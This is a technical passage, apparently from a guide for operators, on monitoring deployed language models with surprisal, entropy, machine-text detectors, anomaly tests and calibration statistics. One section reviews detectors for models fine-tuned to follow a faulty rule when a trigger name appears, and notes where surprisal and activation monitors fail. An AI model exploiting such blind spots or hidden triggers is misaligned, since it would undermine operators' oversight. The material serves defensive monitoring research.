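Many deployed systems change the model's distribution before sampling from it. A temperature setting T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens likelier. Truncation removes unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling, for example, keeps only the k most likely.

Both methods favour low-surprisal tokens. If the operator still scores the output with the original distribution, the average surprisal falls while the entropy stays the same, so the average excess becomes negative. The next table shows this effect for the three-token distribution used to illustrate oddballness (probabilities 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, entropy 0.746).

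| How the software picks the token | Average surprisal | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| Original distribution | 0.746 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 0.647 | −0.099 |
| Two most likely tokens only | 0.628 | −0.118 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.485 | −0.262 |
| Always the most likely token | 0.357 | −0.389 |

A negative average therefore means that the distribution the operator recorded differs from the one the software used. If the average has been about −0.1 for months and suddenly rises to zero, someone may have reset the temperature to 1. Self-scoring can detect this model change without any verdicts. The operator can also score the output with the adjusted distribution, as Mudireddy and colleagues did. The average should then be zero, which makes it a useful check that the logging works.

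### A standardised score for a whole text

For each token in a text, let s be its surprisal and H the entropy of the distribution at that position. The excess is s − H. The distribution also implies how much the surprisal should vary around H:

v = (the sum over all tokens of p · (log p)²) − H².

The standardised sequence surprise of a text is then

z = (the sum of s − H over the text) / √(the sum of v over the text).

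The division expresses the total excess in units of the standard deviation implied by the model's own probabilities. If the text comes from those probabilities, z should have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.

The variances can be added even though the tokens of a text are far from independent, because the tokens' excesses only need to be uncorrelated. Given the text before a later token, an earlier token's excess is a known number, and the later token's excess averages zero if the model draws that token from its own distribution. The product of the two excesses therefore averages zero, so they are uncorrelated.

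Statisticians call such a series a martingale difference sequence. *AdaDetectGPT* (2025), a method for detecting machine-written text, relies on this property and a version of the central limit theorem that does not require independence. Under that theorem, z approaches a normal distribution as the text gets longer, but the approximation is worse when the summed variance differs a lot between texts.

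Suppose a message has 200 tokens, with a mean surprisal of 2.6, a mean entropy of 2.2 and a variance of 4 per token. The total excess is 200 × (2.6 − 2.2) = 80. The summed variance is 800, so z is 80 / √800, or about 2.8. If the normal approximation holds, text drawn from the model would score this high about 0.2% of the time. Mudireddy and colleagues use a more cautious bound, Chebyshev's inequality, under which the chance of a deviation this large in either direction is at most one in eight. Their bound still involves an informal step, because it treats the variances as fixed although they depend on which tokens the model drew.

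The size of z also depends on length. With the same averages, z is 1.4 for 50 tokens and 5.7 for 800. Given enough tokens, a slight but steady mismatch will push z past any threshold, so the operator should also record the excess per token.

Different texts can also have the same z for different reasons. Suppose the model gave its first choice a probability of 0.99 at every position in another 200-token passage, so that the implied variance is 0.21 per token. If 198 tokens match the first choice and the other two are typos, each with a probability of one in a million, z is again about 2.8. The excess here comes from the two typos, whereas the first message was mildly unexpected throughout. A plot of the excess by position would show this difference.

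The argument for adding the variances does not hold for a user's message, because its words were not sampled from the model. The excess may not average zero, and one unusual topic can raise it for many tokens in a row. An operator should therefore compare z with its values on ordinary messages from a reference period rather than with the normal distribution.

The summed variances can also help separate a temperature change from a change in traffic. For temperatures close to 1, the average excess of sampled output is roughly (1 − 1/T) · v, so dividing the total excess by the total variance gives a ratio that depends mainly on the temperature. For the three-token distribution at temperature 0.8, the exact ratio is −0.21 and the approximation gives −0.25.

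### Related scores for detecting machine-written text

Researchers developed very similar scores to decide whether a person or a machine wrote a passage. The earlier detector DetectGPT compared each passage with about 100 slightly altered versions. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaced those versions with a calculation from the token distributions. It subtracts the passage's expected log-probability from its actual log-probability and divides the difference by the standard deviation. When one model supplies all the probabilities, this score is z with the sign reversed. On passages from five models, Fast-DetectGPT took 233 seconds and DetectGPT took about 22 hours.

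Their results also show why it helps to compare actual with expected surprisal. They measured how often a random machine-written passage scored higher than a random human-written one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across the five models and three collections of text, log-probability alone achieved 0.868, entropy alone achieved 0.505, and the standardised difference between actual and expected surprisal achieved 0.989.

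Bao and colleagues report that machine-written passages typically score about 3 and human ones about 0. They attribute the gap to machines' tendency to produce high-probability words. But a passage drawn exactly from the scoring model would average 0, by the same argument as for self-scoring, so a score of 3 must have another cause. Sampling at a temperature below 1 could easily produce it, as could scoring the passage with a different model from the one that wrote it.

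*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) scores text with a ratio. The numerator is the average surprisal of the text under one model. The denominator is the average surprisal that this model would assign to the next-token predictions of a second, closely related model. If the two models were identical, the denominator would be the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, and the score would be the logarithmic inaccuracy ratio for the text.

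The ratio is designed to handle the "capybara problem." At a user's request, GPT-4 wrote a passage about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. Without the request, the passage looks very improbable, so surprisal alone suggests a human author. The topic is also hard for the second model to predict, which raises the ratio's denominator. The passage scored 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901 for human text. An operator can avoid part of this problem by scoring each reply together with the full conversation and standing instructions. The problem is harder to avoid for a customer's first message, because nobody recorded what prompted it.

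Later work still uses these scores. *SPADE* (2026) runs both detectors with newer pairs of Llama and Qwen models, and *FIBER* (2026) uses the Fast-DetectGPT score as its main evidence. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes DNA-DetectLLM, a successor to Binoculars that adds the surprisal of a version of the text built from the model's most likely tokens. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) is the most relevant to setting an alarm, because it notes that neither Fast-DetectGPT nor AdaDetectGPT controls the rate of false accusations. Even if a score's formula resembles a standard statistical test, the score may not have that test's error rate.

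Mudireddy and colleagues applied the same comparison to text the model had not generated. A magazine article and a passage by another company's model both had an average surprisal several standard deviations above Llama's average entropy. Their calculation may exaggerate the gap, because it includes only 100 tokens in the entropy, while the text can contain any token. Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* had an average surprisal several standard deviations below the entropy, which the researchers attribute to memorisation. So a customer who pastes in a well-known text can produce a strongly negative z.

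### Entropy drift in long outputs

When a model scores its own samples, the excess of average surprisal over entropy stays at zero even if the output deteriorates, but the entropy may change. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares the entropy of a model's own output with the model's average surprisal on human text. If the two are equal, the model is entropy calibrated. This comparison can reveal a fault that self-scoring misses, because it includes text the model didn't write.

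The tests covered four families of models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages, stories and programming solutions. Each model continued 5,000 examples from each collection for up to 1,024 tokens. On human text, average surprisal stayed level or fell slightly over the course of a passage. On the models' own output, entropy per token kept rising.

The likely cause is that errors accumulate. During training, a model predicts the next token of a human text, but in use it continues from tokens it has already generated. An unlikely token can put it in a context it rarely saw in training, where its next predictions are more uncertain. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) shows one example in which the entropy rises and the output turns into gibberish, and another in which the entropy collapses and the output repeats itself.

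Ahmed and Singh also give a mathematical limit on the total mismatch, from earlier work by Braverman and colleagues. For a text of T tokens, a vocabulary of M tokens and an average divergence of ε per token between the model and real text, the limit is

√(2ε(T + 1)) · (T log M + log(1/ε)).

With ε = 0.01, T = 100 and M = 50,000, this limit allows a mismatch of about 15 per token. The entropy of one token cannot exceed log 50,000, or about 10.8, so the limit guarantees nothing, and good predictions of single tokens do not ensure stable long outputs.

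Larger models did not do much better on ordinary text. Cao and colleagues estimate that, at a typical rate of improvement, reducing the mismatch tenfold would take ten billion times as much training data. Improvement with size was faster for programming solutions. Lower temperatures and instruction tuning both reduced the entropy of the output, but they also made the models worse at predicting human text. The largest instruction-tuned models had too little entropy rather than too much, but this varied between model families, so an operator cannot assume which way a particular assistant will drift.

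The drift in entropy within an answer also complicates comparisons between weeks. Suppose entropy starts at 2.0 and rises by 0.001 with each token. The average is then 2.1 for answers of 200 tokens and 2.5 for answers of 1,000. If customers start asking for longer explanations, average entropy rises even though the model has not changed. Comparing tokens at the same positions, such as the first 100 of each answer, removes this effect.

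### From the probability of words to confidence in an answer

Even a perfect score on text would say little about whether answers are right. As with "Paris" and "It's Paris", the probability depends on the wording as well as the meaning. If each wording has only one meaning, the surprisal of an answer splits exactly into two parts:

−log P(wording) = −log P(meaning) − log P(wording given the meaning).

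Suppose a model gives the meaning "14 days" a total probability of 0.9, divided equally among nine wordings. Each wording has a probability of 0.1 and a surprisal of 2.30, of which 0.11 comes from the meaning and 2.20 from the phrasing. Another model gives that meaning a probability of only 0.1 but always phrases it the same way, so its surprisal is also 2.30. An operator who sees only this number cannot tell a confident answer from a doubtful one, and an instruction to write in a friendlier tone could change the number without changing the facts in the answer.

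Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, note that trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated on tokens but mostly produce gibberish. They instead define calibration for pieces of information, which requires a model to state each piece about as often as it appears in real text. A model calibrated in this sense can still make false statements. For arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, they prove that its rate of falsehoods is at least close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data. The proof assumes that the model cannot work out unseen facts, so it does not apply to arithmetic, for example.

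To score an answer against a verdict, the operator can still use token probabilities if they cover only the final answer. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) describes this as a way to stop long reasoning from distorting the score. Stated confidence requires only a few extra tokens. In a true/false query, the operator shows the model its answer and asks whether it is true. If "True" gets a probability of 0.6 and "False" gets 0.2, the confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

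Measuring agreement among sampled answers doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but each extra answer takes more compute. If the true rate of agreement is 0.8, the standard error of the estimate is 0.13 with ten extra answers and 0.04 with 100.

| Method | Extra cost per answer | Needs token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the final answer | Almost none | Yes |
| Stated confidence | A few tokens | No |
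| True/false query | One short call | Yes |
| Agreement among samples | Several full answers | No |

Zollo and colleagues avoid most of the repeated sampling. They collect questions without known answers, generate two answers to each and record whether they match. One pair of answers gives a poor estimate of the agreement for that question, but the share of matches across many questions with similar token probabilities estimates their average agreement well. They fit a rising step function from the existing score to this share, and afterwards need only one answer to each new question. In tests of nine reasoning models on five sets of mathematics and general questions, this substantially improved calibration against correct answers.

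Agreement still compares the model only with itself. An assistant that always replies "30 days" has perfect agreement, even after the firm has changed the return period to 14 days. Zollo and colleagues formalize this limitation by showing that the calibration error for correctness is at most the calibration error for agreement plus the average gap between agreement and correctness. More samples can reduce the calibration error for agreement, but measuring the gap requires verdicts on correctness.

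### Access to log-probabilities

An operator who runs an open-weight model can record the full next-token distribution at every position. With a hosted model, the provider decides what the operator can see, which might be the log-probability of each sampled token, a short list of alternatives or only text. This can differ between models, so an operator should check the current documentation for the exact version, including whether log-probabilities are available for the user's tokens and whether they reflect the temperature setting.

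A short list is enough for surprisal but often not for entropy. *Glimpse* (2024), a method for using Fast-DetectGPT with proprietary models, gives an example in which the word "President" has possible continuations with probabilities of 0.37, 0.24 and 0.11. If a service returned only these three, a probability of 0.28 would be missing. The entropy would be about 1.6 nats if the missing probability were split evenly among three other tokens, and about 4.3 nats if it were split evenly among 50,000. Glimpse estimates the missing part of the distribution, so the result also depends on how good the estimate is.

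The Brier rule is much less sensitive to the missing tokens. Summed over all tokens, its expected penalty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, and squaring makes small probabilities almost negligible. In the same example, this penalty must lie between 0.77 and 0.79. An operator with only a short list can therefore calculate the Brier excess quite accurately even when the logarithmic excess is mostly guesswork. If the service returns no probabilities, the operator can still use stated confidence and agreement for answers, and can score users' messages with a separate open-weight model.

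## Finding unusual inputs from the probability of their text

To interpret a message's average surprisal, an operator needs to know how earlier messages scored under the same model. A score of 4 nats per token (nats are the unit for natural logarithms) might be routine if the appliance firm's customers normally paste in serial numbers and error codes, but if they normally write short, plain complaints, the message might be in another language.

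### Building a reference distribution

The operator first chooses a scoring model and freezes everything that affects its probabilities, including the weights, the tokeniser and any text that comes before the message. A small open-weight model on the firm's own computers is convenient, because a vendor can update a hosted assistant at any time. The operator then picks a reference period, such as a month in which the assistant performed acceptably. For every message from that period, the software computes the surprisal, divides it by the number of tokens and stores the result. It makes the same calculation for new messages.

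Scoring only the opening message of each conversation is safest. Hyndman and Frazier (2026), in *Anomaly detection using surprisals*, explain why surprisal is harder to interpret when it depends on changing conditions. It can be high because the outcome is extreme, because the conditions are unusual, or because the model fits the combination badly even though both are ordinary. For a customer's third message, the conditions include the assistant's two earlier replies, so a change in the assistant's style could alter the score even if customers behave as before.

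### Scoring a single message

Hyndman and Frazier score an observation by its tail probability,

p = Pr(S ≥ s),

where s is its surprisal and S is the surprisal of a random observation from normal data. They flag the observation if p is below a chosen level α. If all the data are normal, a fraction α of observations will trigger false alarms.

Calculating p from the model's own distribution assumes that customers write exactly as the model predicts. In a simulation, Hyndman and Frazier drew 1,000 observations from a normal distribution and scored them with a heavier-tailed one. Tail probabilities calculated from the assumed distribution were very inaccurate. Two other estimates, both based on the observed surprisals, were close to the true values.

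The simpler of these, p, is the share of observed surprisals that are at least s. Suppose the firm has 20,000 reference messages, with a mean surprisal of 3.0 nats per token and a standard deviation of 0.8. If a new message has a surprisal of 5.2 and 60 reference messages have surprisals at least that high, p is 60/20,000, or 0.003.

Hyndman and Frazier also give a guarantee for this estimate. With n observations and probability at least 1 − δ, all the estimated tail probabilities beyond some threshold are within

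√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true ones. For 20,000 messages and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.0096, which is three times the estimate of 0.003. The margin is wide because it covers every surprisal beyond the threshold at once. For a single cut-off fixed in advance, the standard error of the estimate is only about 0.0004.

The guarantee requires the model to rank observations in the tail in the order of their true probabilities, though the probabilities it assigns can be wrong. It is doubtful that a language model does this, since one trained mostly on standard English may give a common regional phrase a lower probability than a rare formal one. However, the false alarm rate doesn't depend on this ranking. If new messages come from the same distribution as the reference messages, about 1% of them will score in the top 1% of the reference scores, however the model ranks them. A poor ranking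 only means that the flagged messages may not be the rarest ones.

The other estimate is for very small tail probabilities. At α = 0.0001, only about two of the 20,000 reference messages lie beyond the cut-off, so their share is too noisy to use. Hyndman and Frazier instead fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the highest surprisals (the top 10% in their simulations). The curve can give probabilities even for scores above any seen so far. This method works under broad conditions, but how to choose where the tail starts remains an open problem. In their simulations, scoring with a distribution whose tails were too light did more harm than using one whose tails were too heavy. They compared the two estimates only on simulated data, and used the Pareto curve alone for French death rates and how often cricket batters finished an innings without being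 dismissed. They did not test either estimate on text from users of a language model.

Even with a false alarm rate of α = 0.001, a firm that receives 10,000 messages a day would have about ten false alarms to check daily. For the French death rates from 1816 to 1999, Hyndman and Frazier kept an anomaly only if at least three age groups of the same sex were anomalous in the same year. This left 289 of 31,648 observations, and most coincided with wars, cholera outbreaks or the 1918 influenza. An operator could similarly ignore isolated alarms and investigate when several flagged messages mention the same product.

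### Comparing a batch with the reference

Small changes that affect many messages are easier to find in a batch than in single messages. Suppose the firm's mean surprisal rises from 3.0 to 3.1. A single message scoring 3.1 is unremarkable, but the mean of 1,000 messages has a standard error of about 0.025, so the rise is almost four standard errors. With 100 messages, it would be just over one.

Rare but extreme messages are easier to detect individually than through the batch mean. If five messages in the batch score 6.0 and the rest are normal, the mean rises by only 0.015, well within chance variation, but the tail probabilities of those five messages would reveal them. It therefore makes sense to test both the batch mean and the individual messages.

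A t-test compares the mean scores of the two samples. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares their whole distributions. For every score, it calculates the share of each sample at or below that score, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. With 1,000 new and 20,000 reference messages, a difference of more than about 4.4 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. This test can detect a change that leaves the mean the same, such as an increase in both very predictable and very odd messages.

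Both tests assume that messages are independent, but in real traffic they often aren't. If one business customer sends 300 near-identical messages from a template, those messages provide much less information than messages from 300 separate customers, and the test will overstate the evidence. Limiting the number of messages per customer reduces the problem. The 5% level applies to a single planned comparison, so running a test every day raises the chance of at least one false alarm above 5%.

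### Text that is too predictable

An operator should also look for unusually low surprisal. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a surprisal of 10.5 nats. But the expected surprisal is 32.5 nats and the standard deviation is 6.6, so this sequence is more than three standard deviations below the expected value. The most probable sequence can therefore lie outside what information theorists call the "typical set", the sequences whose average surprisal is close to the entropy.

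*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2019) turned this idea into a test for models of images. These models sometimes gave unfamiliar images higher probabilities than their training images, so the test flags a batch if its average surprisal is too far from the training average in either direction. To set the limit, Nalisnick and colleagues repeatedly drew batches of the same size from normal images held out of training and recorded how far the averages varied.

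Glow, a model trained on pictures of clothing, assigned higher probabilities to handwritten digits than to the clothing. The test flagged 14% of the digit batches when each batch had two images and all of them when each had ten. With ten images per batch, it also falsely flagged about 2% of the clothing batches.

The test failed completely with a different model, PixelCNN, which was also trained on pictures of clothing and then given pictures of letters. The surprisals of the letters and the clothing had almost identical distributions, so the test flagged only 1% of letter batches, even with 25 images in each. A method that also compared the images themselves flagged every batch of ten. These were image models from 2019, but the same thing could happen with text, because any test that uses only surprisal will miss a change that leaves the distribution of surprisals the same.

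### What a change in surprisal implies

When the scoring model and its setup are fixed, surprisal depends only on the text, so a change in the distribution of surprisal means the distribution of messages has changed. A statistical test can give evidence of such a change but can't prove it, because two samples from the same distribution also differ by chance.

The inputs can change without changing the distribution of surprisal, because many different messages have the same surprisal. If half the firm's customers switched from asking about kettles to asking about ovens, and both kinds of question were equally predictable, the distribution would stay the same.

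Even when the inputs have really changed, surprisal does not show what caused the change or whether the probability of each answer changed too. "Inputs" here means the text that reached the scoring model, so the cause might be a new web form that adds an order number to every message. The change might be a pure input shift, or the probability of each answer might also have changed, as with the bad batch of kettles. The shorter return period would not affect surprisal.

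Without a reference period, high surprisal doesn't show whether text is unusual or the model has always predicted such text poorly. Average surprisal, like any average logarithmic penalty, is the entropy of the customers' text plus the model's divergence from it.

Suppose many customers write in Scots and their messages average 4.5 nats per token. This week's average would be the same whether they started writing to the firm last week or have done so for years and the model has always predicted Scots badly. Subtracting the model's own entropy doesn't distinguish the two cases, because a long-standing poor fit also produces excess surprisal. A reference month would show whether the average used to be lower, but not which of the two terms had risen.

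### Evidence from real user prompts

The largest test on real prompts is Seegmiller and Preum (2026), *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They took the opening prompts and replies from 479,000 English conversations in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They created 192 pairs of training and test sets that differed in time (64 pairs), user group (56) or location (72). They grouped users by when they started using the service and how often they used it.

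For each pair, Seegmiller and Preum compared the prompts with four measures. MAUVE and the Δ-score use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the two sets share. Perplexity is e raised to the average surprisal per token, which they computed for the test prompts using a model trained on the training prompts. They also compared 72 pairs of random samples to find out how much the measures vary by chance.

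To measure the effect on answers, they then fine-tuned three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each training set. For every pair, they also trained an "oracle" model on prompts from the same period, group or place as the test prompts. GPT-4o judged which model gave the better answer to each of 100 test prompts. The averages below leave out ties.

| Difference between the sets | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Perplexity score | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle |
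|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.0100 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.0075 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.0186 | 88% | 1% |
| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.0086 | – | – |

A larger shift should give lower values on the first three measures and higher perplexity. MAUVE clearly separated all three kinds of shift from random samples. Perplexity barely separated shifts over time, and it was lower for shifts between user groups than for random samples, so it did not show that shift. It was highest for location, but the values varied widely between pairs. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that the models had seen so much text in their original training that they gave few prompts a low probability.

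This is limited evidence against relying on average perplexity. Some of the perplexity scores are below 1, which the usual formula can't produce, so they must be on a different scale and only their order is informative. The comparison also used one average per set of prompts, and a test of the full distribution or of individual tail probabilities might have detected more.

Larger shifts also didn't always come with worse performance. As the time between training and test data grew, MAUVE's estimate of the shift and the loss rate both increased. But MAUVE's estimate was lower for shifts between user groups than for shifts over time, even though the models lost about twice as often across user groups. An operator therefore can't estimate the loss of quality from the size of a shift.

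A loss means only that GPT-4o preferred the oracle's answer, which may have been just slightly better. Losing 87% of comparisons and winning 2% is a surprisingly large gap between two copies of one base model that differ only in their fine-tuning examples, so the result is worth replicating. Language may explain part of the location result, since one of the sample prompts from Paris is in French even though the data were meant to be English.

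### New subjects, repetition and harmless novelty

Earlier experiments with smaller models help explain why surprisal detects some changes and misses others. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) distinguished two kinds of change in classification tasks. In a background shift, the style or setting changes but the clues to the right answer stay the same, as when a model trained on film reviews receives book reviews. In a semantic shift, the clues change, for example because new categories appear.

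One detector used the text's perplexity under a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on familiar text. The other used a classifier's confidence, treating low confidence as a sign of unfamiliar text. The results below are AUROC values, the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar text as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Familiar text | New text | Perplexity | Low confidence | Change in classifier accuracy (points) |
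|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | Reviews of businesses | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs from another source (RTE) | 0.946 | 0.787 | −22.6 |
| News in five categories | News in 36 other categories | 0.602 | 0.789 | – |
| Wikipedia, four categories | Wikipedia, ten other categories | 0.754 | 0.888 | – |

Perplexity was better at detecting new styles and sources, while low confidence was better at detecting new categories. This may be because surprisal adds up over all the tokens in a text, and most tokens in a news article are common words in familiar patterns. A fluent article on a new subject may therefore contain only a few surprising tokens. If the firm starts selling air fryers, a question such as "Why does it smell when I switch it on?" could have the same wording as a question about a kettle.

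The first two rows show the opposite problem. Perplexity separated the business reviews from the film reviews almost perfectly, yet the classifier did slightly better on the new reviews. The sentence pairs had a similar detection score, but accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5%. An operator therefore can't tell from a high surprisal score whether unusual inputs are reducing accuracy, so someone has to check a sample of the answers.

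Repetition lowers surprisal because a model can easily predict a phrase that has already appeared. Arora and colleagues tested sentence pairs to which other researchers had added "and true is true" five times. The AUROC was 0.196, which means the altered text usually had lower surprisal than normal text. For pairs whose two sentences differed mainly by an antonym, the AUROC was 0.045. An alarm for high surprisal would miss nearly all of these, but one for unusually low surprisal could catch many. Spam and text accidentally pasted twice could also lower the surprisal of a support assistant's inputs.

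Length can also distort the results. When Arora and colleagues used long film reviews as the reference, total surprisal made single sentences from other reviews look extremely familiar because they had fewer tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens removes most of this effect, but the average still varies more for short messages. If each token's surprisal has a variance of 4 and the tokens' surprisals are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the average is 0.63 for ten tokens and 0.14 for 200. The opening words are also harder to predict because the model has little context.

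A single cut-off will therefore flag too many short messages and too few long ones. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that later prompts in their sample tended to be longer and more detailed, so length may well change over time. An operator can track message length and keep a separate reference distribution for each range of lengths.

Scoring the model's reply instead of the prompt doesn't solve these problems. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarise BBC articles and then gave it articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The perplexity of its summaries detected the new sources with an AUROC of 0.424, which is worse than chance. The model sometimes summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted", and a reply like this can be highly probable under the model even though it has nothing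 to do with the article.

### Detectors that use internal activations

While a language model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These can differ between two texts with the same surprisal, so they may reveal changes that surprisal misses. The operator needs a reference set, as with surprisal, and access to the activations, which normally means using an open-weight model.

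Ren and colleagues averaged the model's final-layer activations over all the tokens of a text. They measured how far this average was from the training average using the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where the reference texts vary little. They then subtracted the text's distance to a broad collection of web text, so a positive score means that the text resembles general web text more than the training data. For the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the score had an AUROC of 0.828 when computed from the article and 0.958 from the summary. For informal stories from Reddit, both figures were 0.998.

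In translation, the method did worse than chance on legal texts, with an AUROC of 0.389 for the input and 0.355 for the output. Ren and colleagues found that these texts shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did, which may have made them look familiar.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried the harder task of detecting when a model was using a faulty method to answer, even if the question looked normal. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use an unreliable rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. They gave the detectors easy questions with four names from the first group as normal examples, then tested them on hard questions with other names from both groups.

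This resembles a deployed system in which a small detail of the prompt triggers bad behaviour. Swapping one name for another may barely change the prompt's surprisal, so a surprisal test would probably have little to detect.

The results below are AUROC values averaged across many kinds of detector. A dash marks tasks on which Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two sets of names, so there was nothing to detect.

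| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | – |
| Science questions | 0.52 | – |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic for both models. They were near chance on sentiment for both, and worked on city populations only for Mistral. The science result is hard to interpret because the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Detection with the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.82 across tasks for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. The best of the detectors that could also use unlabelled test examples averaged 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama.

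Using several detectors may improve detection less than operators hope. Johnston and colleagues found that the scores of the main activation-based detectors were almost perfectly correlated across tasks and layers, so these detectors tended to fail together. Detectors based on how much each part of the model affected the answer were less correlated with them, but simply combining the two kinds didn't improve the results.

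Activation-based detectors can also raise alarms about harmless novelty. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector detected unusual prompts about equally well whether the faulty rule gave the correct answer (AUROC 0.83) or a wrong one (0.79). Detection had been easier in an earlier version of the task with only the names Alice and Bob, probably because the detectors could detect the names themselves. Operators should test such a detector on the failures that matter in their deployment, since good results on arithmetic did not carry over to sentiment.

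## Testing whether stated probabilities are right

An operator needs graded answers to check whether an assistant's confidence is right. Suppose the appliance firm has a batch of answers, each with a stated probability p of being correct and a grade y, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The operator has to obtain p in the same way for every answer. We assume for now that the grades are accurate.

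### Excess inaccuracy as a weighted error

Because y is either 0 or 1, any scoring rule for a yes/no outcome has the form

S(p, y) = S(p, 0) + y · [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)].

Expected inaccuracy is the same expression with p in place of y. Subtracting it from the actual penalty leaves

excess inaccuracy = (y − p) · [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)].

Under the Brier rule, the bracket is (1 − p)² − p², or 1 − 2p. Under the logarithmic rule, it is log((1 − p) / p). The excess for one answer is therefore

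(y − p)(1 − 2p) under the Brier rule, and

(y − p) · log((1 − p) / p) under the logarithmic rule.

Both formulas multiply the plain error, y − p, by a weight that depends only on the stated probability, p. If the model is calibrated, nine in ten of the answers it states at 0.9 are right, so y − p averages zero among them, and multiplying by a fixed weight keeps that average at zero. The same holds at every other value of p, so a calibrated model has a mean excess of zero under either rule.

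The rules differ in which errors they weigh most. The next table gives the absolute value of the weight. The last column applies when an operator computes a Brier inaccuracy ratio for each answer and averages the ratios.

| Stated probability | Brier excess | Logarithmic excess | Brier ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 2.20 | 8.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.60 | 99 |
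| 0.999 | 1.00 | 6.91 | 999 |

The logarithmic version, mean excess surprisal, is algebraically the same as the "entropic calibration difference", one of 82 metrics listed in Lane's *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) introduced the metric by adapting a consistency check used in tracking moving objects. Lane describes a positive value as overconfidence and a negative value as underconfidence. Lane also describes zero as perfect calibration, which is too strong because a badly calibrated model can also have a mean excess of zero.

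### Spiegelhalter's test

Even a calibrated model will rarely have a mean excess of exactly zero in a finite batch, so the operator needs to know how far it can move by chance. If p is right, y has a variance of p(1 − p), and the Brier excess of that answer has a variance of (1 − 2p)² · p(1 − p). If the answers are independent, the variances add up. Spiegelhalter (1986), in *Probabilistic prediction in patient management and clinical trials*, used this to test medical forecasts. The statistic is

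Z = Σ (y − p)(1 − 2p) / √( Σ (1 − 2p)² · p(1 − p) ),

where both sums run over all the answers. For a calibrated model and a large batch, Z roughly follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose the assistant gave 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 870 were right. That is 30 fewer than the expected 900, and each one adds 0.8 to the numerator of Z, for a total of 24. The denominator is √(1,000 × 0.64 × 0.09), or about 7.59, so Z is about 3.2. A calibrated model would have a Z at least this far from zero, in either direction, in about 0.16% of such batches.

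Because every answer in this batch has the same confidence, the weight cancels and the logarithmic version of the test gives the same Z. In a batch with mixed confidences, whether the operator detects miscalibration can depend on the scoring rule. For example, a batch might contain 500 answers with a stated confidence of 0.7 and 500 with 0.99, with only one group miscalibrated.

| Fault | Brier Z | Logarithmic Z |
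|---|---|---|
| At 0.7, 325 are right instead of 350 | 2.15 | 1.58 |
| At 0.99, 488 are right instead of 495 | 1.48 | 2.40 |

With the usual cut-off of 1.96, the Brier version detects only the moderate overconfidence, and the logarithmic version detects only the extra confident mistakes. An operator who is most worried about confident mistakes should probably use the logarithmic version, but should choose before seeing the grades, because running both and reporting the larger result raises the rate of false alarms.

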